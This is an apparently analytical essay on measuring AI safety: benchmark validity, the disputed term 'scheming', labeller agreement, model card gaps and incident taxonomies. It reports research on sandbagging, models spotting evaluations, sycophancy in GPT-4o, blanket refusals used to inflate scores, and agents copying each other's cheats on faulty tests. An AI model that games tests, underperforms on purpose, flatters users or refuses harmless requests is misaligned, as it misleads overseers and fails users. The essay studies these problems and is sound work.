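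They think measurement can still work. In their view, the validity of a measure is a matter of degree, and people can test it with checks such as whether the measure covers the whole idea, whether it agrees with trusted measures of the same thing, and what happens when people act on it. Repeating the measurement also helps. One experienced New York teacher got an effectiveness score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, and it is hard to believe that the teaching changed that much.

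Other researchers have since used this approach on AI tests. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies it to language models that judge other systems' output, and *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) cites a survey which found that many benchmarks measure "bias" badly. So a standards body could require a vendor to publish such checks alongside the label. The checks would show how well a test fits one meaning of "fair", but people would still have to choose which meaning to use.

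### When the score becomes the target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, states that the more a social statistic is used to make decisions, the more people will distort both the statistic and the activity it is meant to measure.

Many American school districts, for example, have used changes in students' test scores to rate teachers, and have relied on the ratings when deciding on funding and jobs. Jacobs and Wallach recount that some schools manipulated their scores, and that teachers taught to the test instead of offering a more varied curriculum.

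The developer in the worked example has a similar incentive. Raising the published score from 99% to 99.9% would prevent only nine failures but look good in marketing, while eliminating the untested behaviour would prevent 5,000 without changing the score. The developer might also raise the score by making the chatbot refuse anything that resembles a test question, including harmless requests. Scores can also mislead without any cheating. Yu and colleagues note that models train on so much of the internet that they may already have seen the questions.

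The usual remedy is to make the tests harder to pass by accident or trickery. Testers can keep questions secret, replace them regularly and check whether they appeared in a model's training data. Even a test that developers can partly game may be better than none, because without it they would have less reason to work on the listed hazards. This is a good answer for those hazards, but it gives the developer no new reason to look for the other 5,000 failures.

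### Names that claim too much

A label can also mislead by describing a program as if it had a human ability. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) recounts that in 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised colleagues for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". A researcher who does this assumes what the program is supposed to demonstrate. McDermott advised calling the part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. *Truly Part of You* quotes another of these tests, in which "happiness is a state of mind" becomes "happiness is a G1073".

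Melanie Mitchell makes the same complaint about tests. When programs beat human scores on benchmarks with names like "General Language Understanding Evaluation", newspapers reported that computers were getting better than people at reading. Those programs could do well by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions. Today's models read far better, but a test's name is still not evidence of what the test measures.

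In July 2025 a similar dispute began over "scheming", which AI safety researchers define as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes to use language. Ape researchers emphasised impressive moments, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, without estimating how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded and counted every sign made by a chimpanzee called Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

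Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that much research on AI scheming relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions and a clear theory, and exaggerates its findings. They accept that some studies are better, and they don't deny that AI systems might scheme. In one experiment they criticise, researchers told a model to answer certain dangerous questions wrongly, and it did. The researchers called this "sandbagging", but a model that was only following instructions would do the same. In another, models could distinguish transcripts of tests from ordinary conversations, and the researchers concluded that models "know when they are being evaluated". Summerfield and colleagues object that sorting transcripts doesn't show that a model knows about its own situation, just as a program that tells indoor photographs from outdoor ones doesn't know whether its own computer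 is indoors.

The most important complaint for a shared vocabulary is that researchers use one word for different behaviours. Some use "scheming" for harm that a model does on instruction. Others reserve the word for harm in pursuit of a goal that the researchers only hinted at, or for harm that nobody prompted or rewarded. An overseer needs to know which of these happened, because telling a model to stop can work if it was following instructions but may not work otherwise.

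One researcher who worked on several of the criticised experiments agreed that claims about how often models misbehave need proper controls. But a single example is enough to disprove a claim that a model always follows its rules, and much adversarial testing looks for such examples. The researcher strongly disagreed with the criticism of the wording, because papers without words like "pretend" or "want" would be much harder for outsiders to follow. The words may also be accurate if a model plays a character with beliefs and aims, since users deal with that character. Summerfield and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same idea, because playing a gangster on stage does not make an actor a gangster.

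Another reply is that nobody can define strategic deception without mentioning what the deceiver believes. Summerfield and colleagues partly agree, and would accept "deception" if an experiment showed that a model gave false information while holding an accurate picture of the facts. That test is hard to pass but useful. California's law on frontier models, for example, can require a report when a model deceives its developer, so a company needs some way to tell deception from error.

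Researchers still use the word "scheming". *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (October 2025) applies it to the choices models make when they play games against one another. The paper reports separately what the models did with and without a prompt to scheme, which answers part of the criticism. In one game, every model chose deception over confession even without the prompt. But bluffing in a game is very different from trying to escape human control, and a reader who sees "scheming" in a table of results could easily confuse the two.

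### What critics propose

The easiest proposal to carry out is to state what a test doesn't cover. Yu and colleagues want every benchmark to include a statement of the risks it leaves out, as about a third of the 210 they reviewed do. For a test of *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, this might mean stating that it doesn't cover manipulation spread over several messages. The developer in the worked example would have to publish "99% on the listed hazards, other behaviour untested". However, developers can't list gaps they don't know about.

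An "other" category can catch some of those cases if somebody reads the entries. Star notes that "none of the above" can cover something undiscovered or something shameful, and that the box alone doesn't show which. Reviewers also need a better rule for adding categories than waiting until a kind of case becomes common, since that could hide a few cases of plague. The official list of occupations in Australia and New Zealand puts jobs that few people hold into leftover categories, and Star observes that this rule would make "Prime Minister" a leftover.

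The International Classification of Diseases has "not elsewhere classified" entries throughout, but none at the top level, so doubtful cases don't all collect in one place. An incident database could similarly have an "other" category under each type of harm. A reviewer would then know at least whether a new case was an unfamiliar injury or an unfamiliar breach of privacy.

Critics also want the people affected to add categories. Nurses tried out the Iowa list at work and proposed changes, and it gained more than 50 tasks after 1992. In AI, François and colleagues found too few ways for the communities most affected by harm to take part, and called for broader lists of harms. A student with a facial tic might well name a fault that the engineers of an exam monitor had never seen. But Bowker and Star warn that once nurses' work had names, managers could watch it more closely and give some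 of it to lower-paid staff.

In open-ended auditing, people observe a system before naming its behaviour. Auditors might read a random sample of conversations without a checklist, describe whatever seems wrong and group similar cases into categories. Among 1,000 random conversations from the worked example, about five would contain the untested behaviour, and the chance of drawing none is less than 1%, though the auditors would still have to recognise the behaviour as harmful. A sample of this size has only about a 1% chance of including any of the 10 failures on named hazards. Finding those failures requires targeted tests, so open-ended auditing can supplement a fixed list but not replace it.

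Besides random reading, Yu and colleagues recommend programs that rewrite test prompts in increasingly complex ways, tests written by language models, and experiments with several AIs at once, which can reveal behaviour such as herding that no model shows alone.

### Counting needs a name

Supporters of standard terms reply that nobody can count or regulate an unnamed problem either. The worked example assumes its figure of 5,000, whereas a real developer would have to define the behaviour before two people could count it and get the same answer. An inspector can't order a company to reduce "other", and a buyer can't compare two products on it. The critics' remedies also tend to lead to new labels, as the nurses' campaign did.

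Critics can accept all of this and still object to a fixed list. They want developers to spend part of their testing budget looking for behaviour the list doesn't name, and they want new names added quickly. Supporters of standards have reason to resist quick additions, which would make results from different years harder to compare. Testers could keep a stable core for comparison and add provisional categories that they review often. Vendors would then have two results to report, and would probably advertise the better one.

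## Whether labels are applied consistently and forms filled in

Results that share a label are comparable only if the people who applied it meant the same thing by it. If one labeller records an event as discrimination and another records it as a technical fault, a chart of discrimination cases partly reflects who did the labelling. Similarly, a buyer learns nothing from a form's "Limitations" section if the developer leaves it blank. Supporters of standard vocabularies expect clear definitions and good forms to solve most of these problems, while critics suspect that labels look more reliable than they are. Researchers have tested both labels and forms, though often on small samples.

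### Agreement beyond chance

Inter-annotator agreement is how often people who independently label the same cases choose the same labels. Suppose two people read 100 incident reports and decide whether each incident violated someone's rights. Both say yes to 40 and both say no to 30. They disagree on the other 30, with each person saying yes to 15 that the other says no to. Their raw agreement is 70 out of 100, or 0.70.

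They would have agreed on many of these reports without reading them. Each says yes to 55 of the 100 reports. If they answered at random in those proportions, both would say yes 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of the time and both would say no 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25% of the time, so they would agree 50.5% of the time by chance.

Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here it is (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.39. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so these two people managed only about two-fifths of the possible improvement on guessing.

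Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026), two researchers sorted the written answers to a survey. They agreed 96.7% to 100% of the time, depending on the question, but a measure similar to kappa ranged from 0.678 to 1.

A common scale describes a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" agreement and anything higher as "almost perfect". These boundaries are conventions, and how much agreement people need depends on how they use the labels. A regulator deciding whether one company broke a reporting rule needs more agreement than a researcher looking for a broad trend.

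Kappa suits yes-or-no decisions. When a case can have several labels, researchers often use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels that both people chose by the number that either chose. If one person labels a case "lawsuit" and "compensation", and another chooses both of those and "denial", they share two labels out of three, so the index is 0.67. Unlike kappa, the Jaccard index doesn't correct for agreement by chance, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean the same thing on both measures.

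### People who label incidents

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) presents a detailed form for reporting attacks on AI systems and an early test of it. Two of the researchers first tried the form on 16 incidents and reworded the questions. Three researchers from the team then used the new version on five incidents from existing databases. Their agreement, measured by the Jaccard index, ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 and averaged 0.71, which they call good.

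That is encouraging for a first trial but weak evidence of how well other people would do, because there were only five incidents and the labellers had helped write the form. They still disagreed, most of all about harm, which one of them knew much more about than the other two. They also disagreed about whether an attack would work on other systems, which there is no standard way to assess yet.

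Editors at the AI Incident Database have found harm hard to label consistently too. CSET, the Georgetown University centre, designed its harm labels partly to reduce disagreement between labellers, and revised its definitions, examples and procedures several times. Paeth and colleagues report that the revisions reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it, partly because labellers bring different cultural and personal experiences to a case. Intangible harm was especially difficult because labellers often can't tell whether it happened or only might have. Paeth and colleagues give no agreement figure, so readers can't tell how much the revisions helped.

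Harm isn't always the hardest thing to label. The graduate students who labelled ATBench's short transcripts did better on harm than on what the agent had done wrong. An editor working from a newspaper article about a benefits office has less information than they had.

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They sorted what companies, courts and others do after an incident into 32 categories, such as investigation, compensation and denial. Two people independently labelled 300 records from three incident databases, with up to five labels for each record. The overlap between their labels, measured by a pooled Jaccard index, was 0.66, and they chose exactly the same labels for only 81 records.

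Kappa for the same labels was higher, at 0.76, because it also includes agreement on leaving a label out, which happened far more often than agreement on using one. With 300 records and 32 labels, each person made 9,600 yes-or-no decisions, and the two agreed on about 95% of them.

The average conceals large differences between labels, as these five show.

| Label | Both used it | Only one used it | Neither used it | Raw agreement | Kappa |
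|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on sale or market access | 27 | 4 | 269 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Action by courts or police | 50 | 8 | 242 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Denial and defensive actions | 20 | 22 | 258 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Assessment of impact on society | 20 | 27 | 253 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Protections against conflicts of interest | 1 | 9 | 290 | 0.97 | 0.17 |

Raw agreement was 0.97 for both court action and conflicts of interest. But the labellers agreed on only one of the ten records that at least one of them had labelled a conflict of interest. Almost all their agreement on this label came from the other 290 records, which obviously had nothing to do with the subject. A lawsuit is also easier to recognise than a denial, because a company can express regret about a customer's experience without admitting or rejecting responsibility.

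Popchanovska and colleagues regard the labels as good enough for studying thousands of records together. That works if mistakes are random and cancel out, but one of the two labellers used more labels than the other. The first labeller found restrictions on a system or its features in 39 of the 300 records and the second found them in 56, although their agreement on this label was respectable, with a kappa of 0.71. The measured rate at which companies restrict a faulty product would be over 40% higher with the second labeller's labels, and adding more records wouldn't correct the difference.

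The two labellers saw only the names of the labels. They didn't see the researchers' definitions or rules for borderline cases, such as how to distinguish switching off a feature from managing the recovery afterwards. A supporter of standard definitions can therefore argue that the study shows what happens without them. CSET's experience suggests that definitions would help, though probably not enough to make a denial as easy to identify as a lawsuit.

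### A perfect score on 20 incidents

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports a kappa of 1.00 for a taxonomy that sorts AI product failures into six classes. An experienced engineer at Meta labelled 20 incidents without seeing Bajaj's labels and chose the same class as Bajaj for each one. The engineer considered several cases ambiguous, and Bajaj takes the agreement despite this as strong evidence that the classes are clear.

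Twenty cases are too few to show that. Two people who agree on 90% of incidents in the long run would still agree on all 20 in about one sample in eight. Bajaj discloses that the engineer also wrote a closely related paper on AI failures, so the two may have thought about the subject in much the same way. The sample contained no incidents from the sixth class, operational failures, because Bajaj had found no real ones.

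The test covered only one of the seven things that Bajaj recorded about each incident. The paper's main finding is that 19 of 36 publicly documented failures were "silent", meaning no alarm went off and somebody discovered the problem later. That count depends on a different label, for how quickly people could detect a failure. Only Bajaj applied that label, so the perfect score is not evidence that a second person would have counted 19.

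### Labels from language models

Language models can label far more records than people have time for. Popchanovska and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label 6,893 records. Two people had also labelled 300 of these, and the model's agreement with them (kappa of 0.84 with one and 0.88 with the other) was higher than their agreement with each other (0.76). Bieringer and colleagues had earlier found a Jaccard index of about 0.55 between ChatGPT and human labellers. The tasks were different, but better models probably account for some of the improvement.

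When editors add a category, a model can also relabel all the old records, which human editors rarely have time to do.

But close agreement with people doesn't show that the labels are right. In this study, the model and the two people all worked from a list of responses that the model had extracted from a news article. If the list was wrong, all three could agree on a wrong label. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, checked 375 of the extracted statements against their articles and judged 86.7% faithful. Most of the others had lost a qualification, such as who had made a claim or how certain it was.

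Two of the cases that Popchanovska and colleagues traced show how the label for restricting a system can be wrongly applied or left out. One record concerned ChatGPT falsely telling users that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons. It received the label, but the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of its news-summary tool, a different product. In the other case, the owner of the technology site CNET paused AI-written articles after readers found errors in them, but neither CNET record received the label.

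A consistency test might not catch either mistake. To find them, somebody has to read the original article and compare the label with its definition. Even a correct label in this taxonomy records only that a response was reported, and a company may have announced a new safeguard but never built it.

### Empty fields

Developers leave some sections of model cards blank. In *What's Documented in AI?* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 cards from Hugging Face and found that developers filled in the training section most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. A buyer worried about a model's faults would probably look first at the sections on limitations and evaluation.

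The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor cards or none, and found that adding them was moderately associated with higher weekly downloads. This is more informative than comparing existing cards, because the researchers chose which models got a better one. The result gives developers a commercial reason to write cards, but it doesn't show that users chose more suitable models or even read the section on limitations.

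Nearly all popular models now have a model card. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. In January 2026, 498 had a card of some kind, 376 had some information about safety, and only 106 had an acceptable use policy. The safety check searched for keywords, a low bar, but only 183 cards contained any of the keywords for harmful bias.

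More popular models didn't have more of these keywords. Users of the most downloaded models evidently find what they need elsewhere or do without it.

*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) drew 43 ethical requirements from guidelines, documentation frameworks and existing cards, then checked ten model cards against them. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five were trending on Hugging Face. The praised cards together covered 13 of the requirements, and the trending ones 11. None of the ten explained how the model helps people understand its outputs, and only one directly gave a way to contact the developers, which the original model card proposal had asked for in its first section.

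Ten cards are a small sample, and some of the requirements make little sense for some models. For example, the card for a program that turns text into numbers for a search engine doesn't need to cover how the program avoids manipulating users. Every card should include a contact address, though, so irrelevance explains only some of the blanks.

Some fields look empty because the information is somewhere else. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found 947 different section names in the documentation for five leading models and in 100 model cards from Hugging Face. Information about use appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52 and even licences under eight. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample that Chae and colleagues examined. Alibaba has a usage policy for these models, but their cards don't mention it.

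Ajibode and colleagues surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who reuse them, and found that both groups rely on the same documents but expect important details in different places. Publishers blamed time pressure and technical complexity for incomplete documentation. When reusers can't find something, they compare several websites, test the model themselves or look for signs of what other users think.

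The two groups also have different priorities. When choosing a model, 49% of publishers considered it critical to know which earlier model it was built from, compared with 25% of reusers. Example code was critical for 22% of reusers but only 10% of publishers. Only about one in 14 of the publishers and one in 19 of the reusers whom the researchers contacted took part, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

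A website could prevent many blanks by refusing to publish a card until every required field has an answer, and fixed headings would replace the 97 names for "use". Software can help with existing cards. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) had a language model rearrange 48 cards under standard headings. For the median card, the model lost 4.5% of the individual pieces of information, and only 1.9% of the sections contained something in the wrong place.

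However, making a field required can't produce information that nobody has. Some experts who saw the form by Bieringer and colleagues complained that it asked for things the person reporting an attack wouldn't know, or that a company wouldn't want to share. A good form would let people answer "unknown" or "withheld". Either answer is more useful than a blank, which could also mean that the developer tested the model and disliked the result.

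### Vague entries

Developers who have to write something can still write very little. Chae and colleagues found many safety sections with statements such as "may generate harmful content" but no account of how anyone had tested for such content or what had gone wrong. That warning is true of almost every chatbot, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

Mamirov and colleagues distinguish detailed entries from those that only mention a subject. More than 90% of their 100 Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation measures, usually in detail. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias, but often superficially. The researchers write that safety-critical categories often appear in fewer than half of the cards, but of the safety-related categories they give figures for, only interpretability falls below half, at about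 20%.

Mamirov and colleagues also built a scorecard, which they say has 23 fields, though their table lists 36. Three language models judged what the developers of 50 models had published about each field, and the majority decided. This cost less than $3 in total. The 50 models lost the most points on deceptive behaviour, 148 of a possible 200 (four per model). They report no comparison with human scorers, so a reader can't tell how often the language models gave credit for confident wording that lacked detail.

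On this scorecard, leading developers including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored around 80%. But xAI scored only 14 out of 100 in the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a survey of companies' disclosures that began at Stanford University. The image-generation company Midjourney tied with xAI for the lowest score, while IBM scored 95.

Both results can be right because the two audits measure different things. The Atlas gives 45% of its marks for safety testing and specific dangers, the main subjects of the card for xAI's Grok 4.1. The index also covers a company's training data, its computing power, and how people use its products and with what effects, the areas where companies disclosed least. If a government required "an 80% transparency score" without naming the audit, it would leave largely unsettled what companies had to disclose.

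The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed little about several subjects that the researchers now considered important. The fall doesn't measure how much less any one company disclosed, because the researchers had added new questions and companies, including xAI.

More precise questions can prevent some vague answers. A form could ask a vendor of exam-monitoring software how many faces it used in testing and how many the software missed, instead of asking about "limitations". Chae and colleagues propose a similar safety card for open-weight models that covers the test methods and the earlier models that influenced the new one. Developers often train a model on another model's outputs without mentioning it, which makes it hard for people who reuse the model to trace the source of unwanted behavior.

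Precise forms have drawbacks. Questions about error rates on faces don't suit a product that analyses typing, so each kind of product needs its own questions. Developers may also concentrate on whatever earns the most points, a risk that Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge for their own scorecard. Some useful information can't be expressed as a number, such as a warning that the software behaves strangely when a student wears a headscarf.

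### Wrong entries

An entry can be complete and specific but still false. The audits of model cards don't measure how common this is, because the auditors examine what the cards contain and don't repeat the tests. A card that reports an accuracy of 99% on 10,000 faces counts as fully detailed even if the true figure is 89%.

Toma and colleagues had a language model rearrange existing cards and also write new ones for the same 48 models, using research papers and technical files. Twenty-six of the new cards were entirely correct. The rest typically had a mistake in one section, often a speculative explanation or a citation that didn't support the claim. Conditions were favourable because the researchers had chosen models for their long, detailed documentation. Of the 926 English-language cards they collected from popular models, only 231 had at least 1,000 words of description.

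A stricter form won't fix this and could make it worse. A developer who has to complete 40 fields before a deadline has good reason to let a language model fill them in, and the result may look better than a card that honestly leaves some blank. Software can catch simple contradictions, such as a release date before the end of training, but it can't detect from the form alone that a vendor misreported a test.

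Forms can at least make false entries easier to find. A field for an error rate can require the name of the test, the exact version of the model and a link to the data. An inspector could then repeat the test, or ask the vendor for the recordings if they can't be published because of student privacy. Checking takes time and expertise, and the inspector would need a legal right to see the recordings.

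## Whether fixed lists miss new kinds of behaviour

A developer can fill in every field of a form truthfully and still leave out the most damaging behaviour because the form has no field for it. Critics of fixed lists think this happens often, but the claim is hard to test directly because nobody has a complete count of relevant behaviours from which to calculate the share that a list covers. Researchers have instead counted how many tests and company policies go beyond known hazards, and have compared older lists with real or imagined cases. Records of a few recent episodes also show who noticed a behaviour and how long it took to get a name or a test.

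### What tests and company policies look for

Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 safety benchmarks by whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it, meaning they have evidence of how it occurs. Risk managers call the resulting grid the Rumsfeld matrix, after the former US defence secretary who spoke of "unknown unknowns".

| Group | What the benchmarks test | Example | Number |
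|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Established risks, with set prompts | A fixed collection of jailbreaks | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Expected kinds of failure, with a search for new instances | A program that keeps rewriting prompts until a safeguard fails | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Problems that other researchers have documented but safety testers rarely consider | Worse performance on unfamiliar data | 5 |
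| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody had foreseen | Several AIs copying one another like a herd | 2 |

The format of the tests further limits what they can detect. Yu and colleagues found that 186 of the 210 benchmarks use a fixed set of data and 143 assess each exchange in isolation. A chatbot that gradually persuaded a user to stop seeing friends could pass a test of single exchanges, even one with a category for manipulation, because each reply could look harmless on its own. Only 72 of the benchmarks (34%) state which risks they leave out.

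The researchers sorted the benchmarks by hand and treat the numbers as a guide to trends rather than exact counts. The numbers also measure effort and don't show how much behaviour the benchmarks miss. A jailbreak benchmark should test for jailbreaks, and the search for unforeseen behaviour could reasonably happen elsewhere, such as in a company's own checks before a release.

Few companies promise to make that search. Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies, and one of their criteria was a commitment to look for unknown risks before releasing a model. A framework scores 0% if it doesn't mention the subject and 10% if it barely acknowledges it. For a high score, a company has to describe a dedicated process and explain why its testers have enough time, access and expertise. The company's own search counts for 70% of the score and a search by outsiders for 30%.

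Nine of the 12 companies scored zero. Amazon scored 10%. The chipmaker NVIDIA and the Emirati company G42 each scored 7%, the score for barely acknowledging an internal search and not mentioning an external one.

A company that scores zero may still look for new risks. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended testing in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for it because a research paper may describe an experiment the company has since dropped. OpenAI also scored zero, although its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes pre-release tests meant partly to uncover new risks. The score is still a fair measure of what outsiders can hold a company to.

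In an early version of its framework, OpenAI promised a team effort to find and add new categories of risk, and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete. The version that Stelling and colleagues assessed had no such commitment. Companies scored somewhat higher on promises to watch for new risks *after* release. Meta scored 63%, G42 and the Canadian company Cohere each scored 25%, and no other company scored above 10%. These scores are for the 2025 frameworks, and Anthropic has since replaced its own.

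### Comparing lists with cases

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) compared general lists of harms with 1,331 reported incidents involving people under 18. Most of the incidents came from the OECD's monitor and the rest from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. The researchers tried categories from existing taxonomies on a first batch of incidents and added a more specific type of harm where those categories left out something important about a case. The main additions were sexualisation, sexual exploitation, compulsive use and over-reliance.

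In 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of classmates into fake nude images. A list that has only "exposure to harmful content" misdescribes this case, because the girls in the pictures never used the app and were harmed by how it showed them to other people. Age checks on the app's users would not have protected them.

Sexualisation, sexual exploitation and compulsive use account for 526 of the incidents, or about 40%. Jiao and colleagues didn't count how many of the 1,331 cases the older taxonomies could hold, so the 40% isn't the share those taxonomies would have missed. The broad categories mostly still fit, and the gaps were in the level below them. The researchers also judged for themselves which cases didn't fit. When two of them independently labelled 150 incidents, their agreement on the category of harm was 0.73 on a scale that,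 like kappa, corrects for chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions.

No safety benchmarks were run for the paper, despite its title. Its argument that a model can pass such tests and still harm children rests on cases like that of a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a companion chatbot. According to the paper, a test of single replies can't detect this kind of danger because no single message has to break a rule. That is plausible, and it would apply to the 143 benchmarks that look at isolated exchanges, but nobody has shown that the chatbot would have passed them.

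The study also found no incidents for fourteen of its types of harm to individual children, including desensitisation and stigmatisation. Those harms may be rare or may go unreported, so a lack of incidents is poor evidence that a category is unnecessary, although incident records can show that a list lacks a category.

Researchers can avoid some of this bias by imagining failures before they happen. For *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (August 2026), La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues used a small OpenAI model to write 8,356 scenarios about AI agents going wrong in 2,078 job tasks. They added 233 real cases and sorted everything into 15 categories. They then recorded whether each of ten existing classifications, including the MIT repository and AIR 2024, covered each category fully, partly or not at all.

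Nine of the ten fully covered discriminatory outcomes, and seven fully covered physical risks. Only two fully covered manipulation by the agent itself, because most treated deception as something people do with AI, if they included it at all. Only two fully covered erroneous actions, such as misreading a situation and giving bad advice. None fully covered operational or strategic failures, which mainly hurt the organisation using the agent.

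Some of these gaps are less serious than they look. There is little reason for a list of harms to people and society to include a company's strategic failures. The researchers also judged the matches against their own categories, so different categories could have produced different gaps.

By contrast, a second test by the same team found that older lists missed almost nothing. The researchers asked 26 workers to classify 130 risks with the new taxonomy and two older ones, and let them answer "no good fit". The workers found a suitable category 97.7% of the time with the new taxonomy, and 96.2% and 96.9% of the time with the older ones. However, 52% of the answers under the MIT taxonomy went into a single category, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". One doctor complained that this taxonomy emphasised the technical failure instead of the medical risk to patients. Such a broad category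 rarely leaves anything out, but a hospital with half its problems in that category would still have to sort them again.

### Three behaviours and their names

The history of three recent behaviours shows how a list can have a suitable word and still fail to catch a problem.

| Behaviour | Who noticed it | Label that already covered it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | Some OpenAI testers before release, then users in April 2025 | Sycophancy | OpenAI said on 2 May 2025 that it was adding a test |
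| Emotional reliance on chatbots | OpenAI had researchers studying it by May 2025 | Over-reliance | OpenAI announced a standard test on 27 October 2025 |
| Cheating that spreads between agents | Several research groups in 2026 | Reward hacking | Researchers still used the older name in November 2026 |

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread complaints, including that the model supported delusions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

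This behaviour already had a name, sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, had "an entire section" against it. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its pre-release checks. The tests it did run had good results, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Their approval was a poor safeguard, because people tend to approve of a model that agrees with them. The company had also begun to use thumbs-up ratings in training, which probably made the flattery worse.

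Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each model at length before its release, had said this model "felt" slightly off. They hadn't been told to look for sycophancy, and some worried more about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good results and released the update.

In the same account, OpenAI said its researchers were studying emotional reliance but had not yet made it part of the company's release checks. NIST's 2024 list of generative AI risks had already included relying too much on a system, and the death of the fourteen-year-old had made news that year. But over-reliance was among the types that Jiao and colleagues had to add, so whether a behaviour counts as "missing" depends a good deal on which list a researcher starts from.

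OpenAI reported that GPT-5, launched in August 2025, had made "meaningful improvements" in avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. It published its first scores on the subject on 27 October, in *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), almost six months after it had described the research. It also said that emotional reliance would join the standard safety tests for future models.

The new test checks whether a model's replies break OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. A score of 1 would mean that none did. OpenAI found that the August version of the model scored 0.507 and the 3 October version scored 0.976. The questions don't represent ordinary use, so the first figure doesn't mean that half of all conversations went wrong, but it is still far more informative than the earlier phrase "meaningful improvements". The second figure is weaker evidence about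 how people fare in months of real conversation, because OpenAI wrote both the policies and the test and had worked on this problem between the two versions.

Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. The term was in use by 2016, but most research on it looked at one model at a time. In 2026, several groups reported that the behaviour could spread from one AI agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, then used 17 experiments on 20,111 agents to examine how this happens.

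Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. It could act honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could break its instructions and cheat by writing code just to satisfy the test. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

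In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest agent helped much more, at least when the cheat wasn't already recorded as accepted. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The label "reward hacking" fits all of this. But a system card that reported a 7% rate from tests of single agents would be accurate yet badly misleading to a company that runs agents in teams. Vaid recommends testing models where they can see one another's graded work. The experiments were limited to programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them the researcher planted the first cheat. It is unknown how often such cheating starts and spreads in real companies.

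### The defence of fixed lists

Supporters of standard lists can fairly say that none of these three behaviours needed a new top-level category, and can add that the lists change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, came out on 3 September with a section about models that reason about how they will be graded. Six days later, OpenAI revised the names in that section and its content, and logged the change. A company can revise its own document that quickly, but ISO's rounds of voting take far longer.

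Naming a behaviour also makes it possible to test for it repeatedly. Once "emotional reliance" was a category with its own questions, OpenAI could put those questions to two versions of a model and compare the answers, and it can do the same with every later version. The company's general concern about the subject in May 2025 was not specific enough for such a comparison.

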